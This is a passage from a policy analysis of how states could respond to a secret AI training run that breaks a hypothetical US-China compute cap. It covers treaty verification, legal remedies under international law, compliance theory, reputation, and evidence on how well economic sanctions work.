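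A party with a concern notifies the other party, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and give a clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the same step. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the concerned party can ask the Executive Council for help, including a challenge inspection. Once the Council approves an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. If the Council then finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions" (the draft's term), which range up to sabotage and military strikes. This process is very fast by the standards of arms control. In the hidden-cluster case, inspectors could arrive on day 96, when the run would have grown from 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> to about 3.3×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

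The accused state could also block the Council from acting, because the Council approves inspections and makes its other decisions only by consensus. Suppose China accuses the United States, which replies within five days that the site is a weather-modelling centre. If China then asks the Council for an inspection or a finding of violation, the United States can block either request by voting no. China could do the same if the roles were reversed. The inspection procedure is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it reverses the convention's most useful rule, that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects.

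So the Council could not rule against either founder without that founder's agreement. It would work as a joint commission between the two and have real authority only over the other parties. Scher and colleagues partly accept this. They say that decision-making should reflect who has power over AI, and they expect the United States and China to run their own verification in parallel. The draft also lets a party take protective actions on "credible evidence" before the Council has ruled. The Council reviews these actions afterwards, but again by consensus, so a founder that attacked on bad evidence could block the criticism.

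Taking away the accused state's vote would leave the accuser as the only judge, because the Council has two members. Enlarging the Council would not help under the present rules, since each new member would also get a veto. A better design might add several neutral members, exclude both accuser and accused from the vote, and let inspections proceed by default. Trade law has a similar rule, which makes rulings binding unless every member rejects them. It is unclear whether Washington or Beijing would join a body that could outvote it. Even if they did, nobody could force either of them to obey a ruling, so its main use would be to persuade third countries to help.

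The draft requires the Technical Body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. A separate rule protects the names of whistleblowers, but a government that submitted its intelligence about a hidden cluster would still be giving it to the suspect, so it would probably withhold its best evidence.

### Responding before the evidence is conclusive

Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder of responses to ambiguous findings, from requests for clarification up to partial penalties. This avoids some of this problem because the early steps need no verdict. Verifiers could begin by sampling a suspect facility more often. The IAEA does something similar when it makes a nuclear plant repeat its physical inventory, which is slow and expensive enough to give operators a reason to keep good records. Next, the verifiers could ask for more information. An automated compliance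 test that might normally report only yes or no could instead release a few kilobytes. That might settle the question without revealing a whole model, although it could still leak an algorithm.

A precautionary pause is more drastic. Switching off a state's declared data centres shows that nobody is cheating in them, but it does not affect an undeclared cluster. If the suspected violation is a hidden cluster, a pause would only be an expensive way to put pressure on the state.

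Partial penalties are meant for a state that commits many small violations, each with a plausible excuse. If the evidence suggests a 60% chance of cheating, the other side might impose about 60% of the full penalty. This makes sense as deterrence, but the law has no category for a probable breach. If the accused state turns out to be innocent, any part of the penalty that only a breach could justify was unlawful. Negotiators who want partial penalties should therefore write them into the agreement or limit them to acts that are lawful even without a breach.

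### Suspending the agreement

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* sets out the general rules on broken treaties. China is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

Article 60 allows one party to a bilateral treaty to terminate it, or suspend all or part of it, if the other commits a material breach. A material breach is an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Training at three times an agreed cap would qualify, but filing the register of chips a week late probably would not.

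If one party to a treaty among many states breaks it, the others can jointly suspend or end the treaty only if they all agree, so a single state friendly to the violator can prevent it. But a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any party except the violator may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a cap on AI training would probably count too, because each state accepts the cap only on the understanding that the others will.

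Before suspending the treaty, an injured state must notify the other parties, explain what it intends to do and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If any party objects, they must all seek a peaceful solution. The convention does not define special urgency. A training run that will finish in 200 days seems likely to qualify, but the violator would disagree. A state that learns of a breach and carries on as if nothing had happened can lose the right to suspend, so a government that kept quiet for a year to protect an informant would risk losing that right.

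Suspension frees the injured state from the cap. It doesn't stop the secret run or cancel the violator's responsibility for it.

### Countermeasures

Under the Commission's articles, a state that breaks an obligation must stop, offer guarantees against repetition if the circumstances call for them, and repair the damage. Where possible, repair means restoring the earlier situation. In the hidden-cluster case, the violator would have to end the training run and delete the partly trained model. Inspectors could confirm fairly easily that the run had ended, but they could hardly rule out a hidden copy of the model, and the engineers would keep what they had learned.

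To make the violator do these things, the injured state may take countermeasures, which means temporarily suspending obligations it owes to that state. For example, it might freeze the violator's assets in breach of an investment treaty. The suspended obligation need not concern AI, although the International Law Commission (2001) notes in its commentary that a closely related response is more likely to be proportionate. Countermeasures may be used to press for compliance but not to punish, so they must end once the violator has complied. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights or the protection of diplomats. The injured state must also keep taking part in any dispute procedure the two sides have agreed on.

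Proportionality is partly a matter of judgment. In a 1978 air services dispute, France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States moved to suspend Air France's flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost the French more, but the tribunal accepted it because the dispute involved an important principle as well as money. The ICJ was stricter in 1997, in a case about a joint dam project on the Danube. Hungary had wrongly abandoned the work, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river. The Court found this disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its share of a common resource. A secret run at three times the cap is a serious breach of an important rule, so a severe economic response would probably be proportionate, but a response that crippled hospitals or the civilian power supply would not be.

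Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible. The injured state's most natural reply to the hidden cluster is to train above the cap too, which is only partly reversible because the state can stop training later but can't unlearn how to build the model. The Vienna Convention similarly bars a state that suspends a treaty from doing anything that would prevent the treaty from coming back into force. A lawyer for the injured state would answer that the violator had already made a full return to the situation before the violation impossible.

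Before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the violator to comply, give notice of the measures and offer to negotiate. It may first take urgent measures needed to preserve its rights. The Commission was thinking of a violator that could empty its foreign bank accounts within hours. The same reasoning might cover an order freezing computers the violator rents abroad before it could copy the model.

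A state that responds to a violation also risks being wrong about it. The International Law Commission says that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and that sincere belief in a breach is no excuse if the belief is wrong. Allies that join in take a legal risk too, because only injured states clearly have the right to take countermeasures, and the Commission described the practice of other states taking them as controversial. If the agreement were only between the United States and China, a country such as the Netherlands could not safely help the injured state by breaking its own commitments.

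### Unfriendly acts that need no excuse

Injured states and their allies can always use retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no obligation. Common examples are ending voluntary aid, sending diplomats home and refusing to sell goods that no treaty obliges a state to sell. The same embargo can be retorsion against one country and a countermeasure against another, depending on what the state imposing it has promised each.

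Retorsion is well suited to ambiguous evidence because it requires no proof, notice or ruling, and a state that turns out to be wrong has been unfriendly but has not broken the law. But it works only if the state still has something to withdraw. Rivals that have already cut off each other's advanced technology have less left to threaten to withdraw, and a state that has signed many trade agreements can lawfully take fewer unfriendly measures.

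The Security Council can go further by ordering all UN members to impose sanctions or by authorising force. It needs to find only a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not a treaty violation. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea after a nuclear test, although North Korea had announced three years earlier that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the United States and China can each veto such measures, this could be useful only against a third country that both agreed was hiding a cluster.

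### Leaving the agreement

Arms control treaties usually let a member leave if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, and the MIRI draft requires 12 months. The MIRI draft also requires the departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or make them permanently inoperable, before it leaves. This condition goes beyond what MIRI found in earlier treaties.

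The draft requires a state to give up its chips before it withdraws, to stop it from leaving in order to race ahead. But a state that intends to race is unlikely to comply, and Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions after North Korea's withdrawal did not stop its weapons programme. They mention stronger barriers, such as switches that would let each side shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. The condition is hardest on an injured state. If China discovered an American cluster and followed the withdrawal rules, it would spend a year disarming while the American run finished. China would do much better to rely on Article 60, and the draft would be clearer if it stated whether that is permitted.

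The timing of each response can be compared in the hidden-cluster case, where the injured state finds the cluster on day 90:

| Response | Needs a breach? | Earliest start | Training completed by then (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | No | Day 90 | 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> |
| Urgent countermeasures | Yes | Day 90 | 3.1×10<sup>26</sup> |
| Other countermeasures, if the demand and offer of talks take a week | Yes | Day 97 | 3.4×10<sup>26</sup> |
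| Suspension after three months' notice | Yes, a material one | About day 180 | 6.2×10<sup>26</sup> |
| Withdrawal under the MIRI draft | No | Day 455 | 10<sup>27</sup>, reached about day 290 |

### If the deal is not legally binding

The first US-China agreement on frontier AI might well be a political statement rather than a treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed, without signing a treaty, that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title. A "joint statement" can therefore be binding if the two governments meant it to be, and they would be wise to say whether they do.

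If the deal is not legally binding, a secret training run breaks a promise but not international law. The other side therefore has no legal right to demand reparation or take countermeasures, such as breaking a trade or investment treaty in reply. But it can respond faster, because it can exceed the cap itself on the day it finds the cluster, without three months' notice or proof that would satisfy a court. It can also still use every form of retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts). However, the violator can leave the deal at any time without giving a reason, and might prefer that to hiding 100,000 chips.

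## Can reputation and negotiation bring a violator back into compliance?

Governments usually respond to a suspected treaty violation by talking about it. Whether this works depends largely on why the violation happened. A state that misread a rule may need only an explanation, but one that broke it for a large gain will stop only if it has some reason to give up that gain.

### The management school

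Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, made the best-known case for treating violations as problems to solve rather than offences to punish. In *On Compliance* (1993), they argued that states rarely set out to break their treaties, because negotiators spend years fitting a treaty to their governments' interests. They added that officials then follow the treaty by routine because they don't have time to reconsider every rule. Chayes and Chayes admitted that nobody can prove this view with statistics. They adopted it as a working assumption because the rival view, that states comply only when they benefit, is equally unprovable and directs attention to sanctions that governments seldom use.

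They traced most apparent violations to unclear treaty language, states' inability to carry out their promises, or the time that large social and economic changes take. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, for example, only about half the members had fully reported their use of ozone-damaging chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures, so punishing them would have achieved little. The remedies that follow from this view are clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing.

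Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty could survive some violations, much as a speed limit does when drivers exceed it by ten miles an hour. But they expected less tolerance where other states' security depended on compliance. In the 1970s, the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning plans for plants that could have extracted plutonium from spent nuclear fuel.

Their explanations do not fit every case. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, had clear language and gave its members ample time, but some still missed their targets. States with more political capacity did no better than the rest.

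### The enforcement school's reply

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance is generally high but disputed the reason. They argued that states may comply because they choose treaties that require little of them. As an analogy, they imagined a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsing is useless, when the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

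Downs and his co-authors measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Like Barrett, they expected larger rewards for cheating to require stronger punishments. In the paper's model of two countries with 100% tariffs, threatening just two periods of punishment is enough to enforce a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Even the threat of permanent punishment cannot enforce a cut of more than about 37%.

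Some famous arms control treaties were shallow. SALT II, a US-Soviet agreement of 1979, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. But the START treaty of 1991 cut strategic warheads by about 40% with no provision for punishment. Downs and colleagues acknowledged this, but the Soviet system was breaking down at the time, and it is hard to tell how much of the cut the treaty caused.

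Their best example is the regulation of oil tankers, which both schools claim as a success. For more than two decades after 1954, tankers discharged far more oil at sea than an international agreement allowed. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect. The management school attributes the change to a rule that inspectors could easily check. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, and that detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

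The cap in the hidden-cluster case is deep for a state that wants to train at 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, since the state would have to give up nine-tenths of the planned computation. It would be shallow for a state whose largest planned run was 5×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Because developers tend to plan larger runs over time, a shallow cap could become deep within a few years. Several years of perfect compliance while the cap was shallow would be weak evidence that states would comply once it was deep.

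The enforcement school therefore better explains compliance with a strict training cap, unless both governments fear the forbidden systems enough to hold back anyway. The management school better explains compliance with the duties around the cap, such as keeping chip registers and filing reports, which officials are more likely to neglect than to defy. Roberts describes arms controllers reaching a similar conclusion, that getting willing states to comply is a fundamentally different task from getting unwilling ones to do so.

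### How reputation is supposed to work

Even without formal penalties, a violator may win smaller concessions in later negotiations. Guzman (2006) argued in *Reputation and International Law* that a reputation for keeping agreements is valuable because other states make larger concessions to a partner they trust.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from a new agreement if its partner kept it and lose 30 if the partner broke it. If the state thinks the partner is 90% likely to comply, the agreement is worth 6 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30). If a past breach has lowered that estimate to 60%, the agreement is worth −6. The partner must then offer concessions worth at least 6, or accept inspections that would limit the damage from another breach.

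In Guzman's theory, a state's reputation changes only when it does something others did not expect. Suppose others expect a state with a good reputation to comply at a cost of up to 50, and a state with a bad reputation only up to 20. If the first state breaks a treaty that would have cost it 35 to keep, its reputation suffers. If keeping the treaty would have cost it 200, the breach surprises nobody and does little harm to its reputation.

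Under this theory, if both governments believe that the winner of an AI race would gain an enormous advantage, neither will be very surprised to find the other cheating, so reputation will matter least where the temptation to cheat is greatest. But a violator should also be able to improve its reputation by behaving better than expected, for example by stopping a secret training run that everyone expected it to finish.

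Michael Tomz's *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007) supports the general idea with evidence from three centuries of lending to governments. It examines how investors treated first-time borrowers and how borrowers' access to credit changed as they built up a record. Tomz concluded that concern for reputation sustains both lending and repayment, and that investors change their opinion of a borrower when it acts contrary to their expectations, much as in Guzman's theory. But lending is an unusually favourable setting for reputation, because governments need to borrow repeatedly and a lender with doubts can simply charge more interest. The United States and China would have few comparable AI agreements to negotiate, and neither could find another partner of the same importance.

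### Why a breach may cost less than expected

A state can be reliable in one area and unreliable in another. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, compared such a state to a hired teenager who turns out to be bad at building websites. An employer who had known him for years would not ask him to teach programming, but might still trust him to look after the house.

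Downs and Jones argued that a breach should make other states doubt an agreement only if the same kinds of pressure affect how hard it is to keep and the violator values it no more than the one it broke. A secret training run would therefore cast doubt on the violator's promises about chips or military AI, but not necessarily on its promises about fisheries. A government might still impose trade sanctions, but Downs and Jones would class that as coercion because the sanctions would not arise from new doubt about whether the violator will keep its trade agreements.

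Governments may overestimate how far the damage to their reputation spreads. In a pair of survey experiments, Americans and South Koreans read about an imaginary case in which South Korea broke a treaty on prisoners of war. The Americans became less confident that South Korea would keep a closely related agreement, but the effect faded for agreements on more distant subjects. The South Koreans expected the loss of confidence to spread to those agreements too. Such a fear could help deter a violation even if it is mistaken.

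The people who decide to cheat may also have left office before the consequences arrive. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, argued that scholars are wrong to treat a state as one long-lived person. If a breach will do a country 10 units of harm a year for ten years, a leader with two years left has reason to count only 20 of the 100. Unelected leaders are not necessarily more patient, since one who fears being overthrown may plan for an even shorter period than an elected president.

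If other states blame the breach on a particular leader, a successor can repair the country's reputation fairly easily. This weakens deterrence but makes it easier to end a violation, because a new government can shut down a secret project and blame its predecessor. The repair takes longer if foreigners conclude that the country's voters or political system would allow another violation.

Brewster also observed that excluding an unreliable state defeats the purpose of an agreement that can't work without it. Shutting a large polluter out of future climate treaties could do more harm than its original violation. The problem would be worse for a US-China agreement on AI, since excluding either country would leave no agreement.

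*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* proposes that a breach can lead other states to see the violator as a security threat, in addition to shutting it out of treaties. The United States and China already distrust each other, so this would mainly affect how third countries treat the violator. Some of them might become more willing to restrict sales of chips or equipment to it.

### Matching the response to the cause

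The management approach works best for disputes over how to count FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 8×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model, another 1.5×10<sup>25</sup> to refine it, and 2×10<sup>25</sup> to generate artificial training data with an older model. The total is 1.15×10<sup>26</sup>, which exceeds a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. If the data generation doesn't count, the total is 9.5×10<sup>25</sup> and the developer has complied. Both sides could sincerely believe their own count. The sensible response is to agree on a counting rule, apply it to future runs, and perhaps deduct the excess from the developer's next allowance.

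Sharing such rules before anyone relies on them would help. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to test parts of a space-based missile defence without breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. A legal unit in the Defense Department checked each proposed test against detailed rules and concluded that the programme complied. But the rules were secret and often depended on design limits that outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes doubted that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. A government that counts its own FLOP by a private method should expect the same distrust. If it repeats a claimed mistake after the two sides have settled the rule, it can no longer blame ambiguity.

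When a company exceeds the cap without its government's permission, the problem is the government's limited ability to enforce the cap. Even rich countries with strong regulators miss violations. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, for example, bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany. The injured state should first share what it knows with the host government and ask it to stop the run, secure the model and let inspectors confirm both. The request also tests the host's good faith, because closing the site within days would cost a complicit government the project it was protecting, while a government that knew nothing would lose little.

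A secret government project is different, because nobody assembles 100,000 chips in hiding due to a misread clause or a shortage of trained officials. Offering clarification and help would mainly give the violator time. In the hidden-cluster case, the cluster would add about 2.4×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP during each week of talks, or nearly a quarter of the cap. American diplomacy eventually persuaded the Soviet Union to give up an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it took years, and the secret run needs only 200 more days. The two governments would still have to negotiate how to end the run and what to do with the partly trained model, but the injured state should insist that the violator switch off the cluster before those talks begin, and should prepare other measures in the meantime.

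### When to accuse in public

Publicity can make a violation more damaging to the government responsible, but it also gives the accused government a chance to reply. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested how well such replies work. In survey experiments, they presented members of the American public and foreign policy professionals from around the world, the latter recruited through LinkedIn, with alleged military aggression or human rights abuses by a foreign government. They varied whether that government denied the facts, attacked the law or the institutions behind it, or claimed that special circumstances made the law inapplicable. They also varied whether an international organisation answered the government.

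Denials and claims of special circumstances both made people less willing to punish the government. Attacks on the law had no significant effect. A rebuttal from an international organisation fully cancelled the effect of a denial, but only partly cancelled the effect of claiming special circumstances.

A state accused of hiding a cluster could claim that the site was a weather-modelling centre. It could also admit the run but say that it was testing defences against dangerous AI, or that its rival had cheated first. Inspectors could refute the first story but would have more trouble with the others. If the accused state could veto any finding by the treaty's own council, as in the MIRI draft, it could block even that rebuttal. Morse and Pratt also argue that support for punishment depends on outrage as well as certainty. Excess computation is unlikely to shock people as torture or an invasion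 does, so an accuser would need especially clear evidence.

An accusation can even help the accused government at home. *Strategies of Contestation* reports a survey experiment on violations of rules on torture, chemical weapons and trade. It found that governments can use such allegations to their political advantage, within limits set by their supporters' views on foreign policy. A leader whose supporters want to win an AI race might present a secret training run as a patriotic achievement.

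Going public also makes it harder for either side to back down. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to show that leaders lose public support when they make a foreign threat and don't carry it out. An accuser that publicly promises consequences therefore makes its threat more credible, but its leader will lose public support by later accepting a compromise. The accused leader may face a similar problem, since stopping the run after a public denial would mean admitting to a lie.

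A private demand with a short deadline is therefore usually a better start than publicity. It lets the violator stop without humiliation, and it does little harm to the injured state if the evidence turns out to be wrong. Publicity becomes more useful if the violator refuses, especially if the injured state can show its evidence, a neutral body can confirm it, and third countries must be convinced before they will help. Publicity is more likely to make the accused state defiant if the evidence must stay secret and the only accuser is a rival. In the hidden-cluster case, the injured state might make its demand on day 90 and publish its evidence a week later if inspectors still had no access to the site. Waiting much longer would use up the time it needs for a stronger response.

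## How often do economic sanctions make a state stop?

If a violator ignores both a private demand and a public accusation, the injured state will probably turn next to economic sanctions, which restrict trade, finance or travel for a political purpose. Researchers call the state that imposes sanctions the sender and the state it wants to influence the target. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), a review later published in the *Annual Review of Economics*, counted about 600 sanctions programmes in force in 2023, up from about 200 a decade earlier. Most studies find that sanctions, once imposed, usually fail to change the target's policy. Governments keep adding more partly because they use sanctions for several purposes, and a sanction can fail at one and succeed at another.

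### Coercion, denial and signalling

Coercion means making a government lose so much by keeping a policy that it chooses to stop, even though it could carry on. According to Iacoviello (2025), in *International Economic Sanctions*, the losses must rise until they exceed what the policy is worth to the government.

Denial takes away a state's means of carrying out a policy, so it can work even if the state never changes its mind. The political scientist Robert Pape distinguished denial from coercion in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), a study of past sanctions. He used the term economic warfare for attempts to weaken a rival's whole economy, and strategic embargo for withholding particular goods that its military needs. The Allies intended their blockade of Germany in the First World War both to coerce and to deny. Pape judged that it contributed to Germany's military defeat but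 failed as coercion, because the German government gave up only when it saw that its military position was hopeless.

Governments also impose sanctions to show disapproval or resolve. President Reagan did so in 1983 after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner. According to an essay in Cato Unbound, officials in such cases had little hope of changing the target's policy. These sanctions may still influence other states. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) cites a statistical study which found that sanctions against one side in a military conflict modestly reduced the chance that the target, or countries in a similar position, would enter new conflicts over the next five years. Sanctions that failed to stop a secret training run might likewise discourage another country from starting one.

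### Why success rates run from 4% to 56%

Hufbauer and his co-authors produced the best-known count. They studied 174 episodes from 1914 to 2000 and split some by target or phase, which gave 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the sender achieved its goal, and how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partly achieved goal to which sanctions made a modest contribution just qualifies. They found 70 successes, or 34%. The rate would have been 54% if they had counted only whether the sender got what it wanted, so senders often got their way mainly for other reasons.

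Pape re-examined the previous edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and if there was no more credible explanation for the concession. Pape decided that force had settled 18 of the 40 cases, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. That left five successes, or just over 4% of the 115 cases.

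Some of these corrections are hard to dispute. The earlier count listed India's takeover of Hyderabad in 1948 as a success for sanctions, although the Indian army had conquered the state in four days. Other corrections depend more on judgment. Pape attributed the British and French withdrawal from Suez in 1956 to a Soviet nuclear threat, but many historians give more weight to American pressure on the pound. Pape also rechecked only the claimed successes, so the recount could lower the success rate but not raise it. The recount excludes from the successes any case in which force and economic pressure may both have mattered. That is reasonable for judging sanctions on their own, but less useful to a government that plans to combine them with other measures.

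*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes a dataset that covers a much wider range of disputes. Of its 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of all the cases were trade disputes, which Pape would exclude. The target at least partly gave in to the sender in 27% of cases. The rate rises to 56% if negotiated settlements also count and cases that were unfinished or had an unknown outcome are left out.

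| Count | Cases | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pape | 115 episodes, 1914–1990 | The target concedes, and nothing else explains it better | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, narrow definition | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | The target at least partly gives in | 27% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | The sender at least partly achieves its goal, and sanctions helped | 34% |
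| Morgan and colleagues, broad definition | 1,024 cases with a known outcome | The target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 56% |

How a study counts unfinished cases can change its success rate just as much. The Global Sanctions Database, which Felbermayr and colleagues use, holds 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. In 455 of these, the sender wanted to defend human rights. About 40% of those 455 ended in total or partial success and another 40% were still in force, so the success rate is about 40% if ongoing cases are counted and about two-thirds if they are not. The database also takes its outcomes from official statements, mostly by the senders, who have a reason to claim success.

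Selection explains much of the remaining gap. A target that expects to give in under sanctions is better off giving in when threatened, so senders mostly impose sanctions on the targets that are hardest to move. Suppose senders threaten 100 states. Forty give in at once. The other 60 refuse and are sanctioned, and 12 of them give in later. Sanctions worked in 20% of the cases where they were imposed, but threats and sanctions together worked in 52% of all cases. In the data that Morgan and colleagues collected, 262 of the 576 successes on the broad definition came at the threat stage.

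Counting threats has its own problems, because a government may threaten sanctions mainly when it expects to win, and a single campaign can distort the figures. In 71 of the 186 non-trade cases from 2000 to 2005, the United States threatened sanctions against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court unless they exempted Americans from prosecution.

Recent work has not narrowed the range of estimates much. At the end of 2025, Iacoviello still cited a success rate of about one-third for imposed sanctions and over one-half when threats are also counted, and noted Pape's objection that the usual figures are too optimistic. The same review cites evidence that the share of successful sanctions peaked in 2016. The later decline may partly reflect unfinished cases, since 95% of the sanctions that began in the 2020s were still in force when Felbermayr and his co-authors wrote. Studies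 also still differ in what they count as a sanction. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (2026) includes tariffs and export controls whenever a government uses them for political pressure.

The lower rates are the better guide to the hidden-cluster case, because a state that secretly assembles 100,000 chips has gone ahead knowing that discovery would probably bring sanctions. Unless it misjudged how the other side would respond, it belongs with the 60 states that stood firm.

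### When targets give in

Sanctions succeed much more often when the demand is modest. Hufbauer and colleagues found success in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, compared with about 30% when the goal was to weaken the target's military or bring about another major policy change. An injured state might see a demand to end a secret training run as modest, because it only restores what both sides had agreed, but the violator would probably see it as major.

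Sanctions also work better between friendly states. The success rate was 46% when sender and target had been on cordial terms, 33% when relations were neutral and 19% when they were hostile. In most of the successes between hostile states, the sender had also used or threatened force. A friendly target has more to lose from a quarrel and worries less that a concession will invite further demands. Close trade ties also seem to help, but the evidence is weaker. The sender accounted for an average of 33% of the target's trade in successful cases and 29% in failures, a difference that was seldom statistically significant after controlling for other factors.

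Studies differ on whether a large coalition helps. Morgan and colleagues found that 51% of multilateral efforts succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successes and failures had the same average level of international cooperation, probably because senders seek allies mainly when their demands are difficult. Among the cases with major goals, cooperation was higher in the successes. But building a coalition takes time, and reluctant members may insist on weaker measures. Coalitions may also be harder to form now. The Italian think tank IAI reports that American and European coordination on sanctions has become much rarer under the second Trump administration.

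A target also needs a reason to think that giving in will end the sanctions. If it expects them to continue regardless, it will do better to spend its money on adapting. Iacoviello points out that few people expect the United States to lift its limits on China's access to chip-making technology, however China behaves. Such limits may slow China down, but they give it little incentive to change a particular policy. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, recommend that governments decide before imposing sanctions how they would ease them and what they would do if the sanctions failed. An AI agreement could state which sanctions would end once inspectors confirmed that a cluster was off, and which would remain until the violator had deleted the model.

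Sanctions that succeed tend to cost the target more. Excluding the extreme case of Iraq, Hufbauer and colleagues put the average cost to the target at 3.3% of national output when sanctions succeeded and 1.6% when they failed. For a $20 trillion economy, 3.3% would be $660 billion a year.

### Russia and the problem of large economies

Most of this evidence comes from large countries putting pressure on much smaller ones. In the cases that Hufbauer and his co-authors studied, the sender's economy was typically about 105 times the size of the target's. They found that the exact ratio mattered little within a very broad range. But China's economy is more than half the size of America's, so the usual success rates may be a poor guide to sanctions between the two.

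Russia is the best recent test of sanctions on a large economy. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the main international payment messaging system and restricted sales of advanced technology. The sanctioning countries' combined economies were more than 20 times the size of Russia's. According to Felbermayr and colleagues, scholars almost universally expected the sanctions to do serious damage to Russia's economy but not to make it withdraw from Ukraine. Russia was still fighting there at the end of 2025.

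One reason is that Russia had time to prepare. Iacoviello describes how the limited sanctions that followed its annexation of Crimea in 2014 gave it eight years to build up its defences and change its suppliers. The League of Nations made a similar mistake in 1935, when it imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia but left out oil. Italy became more self-sufficient, and the League's members gave up before Italy did.

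Russia also found other customers. China and India bought 26% of its crude oil exports in 2021 and almost 75% in early 2023. Russia kept importing goods as well, many through China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. One estimate in the review by Felbermayr and his co-authors suggests that closer trade with China, India and Turkey might have more than made up for the trade Russia lost with the sanctioning countries. That seems optimistic, since Russia had to sell its oil at a discount, but it shows how much a few large partners can help a sanctioned state.

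*Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models sanctions with three countries: a sender, a target and a bystander that trades with both. In its numerical example, a complete embargo by the sender alone can reduce the target's welfare by at most about 1.45%. If the bystander keeps its tariffs at zero, the maximum falls to 0.6%. The sender can offer the bystander better terms to join the sanctions, but the target can make an offer too. For some intermediate levels of sanctions, the target outbids the sender because avoiding the damage is worth more to it than the sender is willing to offer. The model is stylised, but the competition it describes is realistic, and a large economy has more to offer a bystander than a small one.

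A state imposing sanctions can also threaten third countries and their companies. The French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions. Research cited by Felbermayr and colleagues found that American sanctions cost Cuba more through their effect on its trade with other countries than through the loss of trade with the United States. This kind of pressure depends heavily on other countries' need for the dollar and for American banks, and IAI expects it to weaken as potential targets build alternatives. China has no equivalent hold over international payments, so it would have to rely more on trade if the United States were the violator.

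Substitutes also become easier to find over time. Trade sanctions on Iran, for example, led some of its farming sectors to raise production by up to 30%. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average, compared with 8.4 years for failures. Stubborn targets also make episodes last longer, so delay doesn't fully explain the difference. But the pattern supports their advice to impose strong sanctions at once instead of tightening them gradually.

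### What sanctions could do about the hidden cluster

In the hidden-cluster case, cutting off the violator's supply of new chips would not stop the training run, because the 100,000 H100-equivalents it needs are already installed. Losing access to replacements would barely slow the run. If 10% of the chips failed each year and none could be replaced, the remaining 200 days would become about 206.

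The same embargo could do much more to the next run. Suppose the violator wants to follow its model with one that takes 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, ten times as much computation:

| Chips available for the next run (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000, with no embargo | About 290 days |
| 400,000, with smuggling or domestic production | About 2 years |
| 100,000, with a fully effective embargo | About 8 years |

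Better algorithms would shorten all three times. Withholding chips could still be worthwhile if it gave the injured state a few years, even if the violator never admitted or regretted anything. China would be less able to withhold chips from the United States, though it could restrict some materials that chipmakers need.

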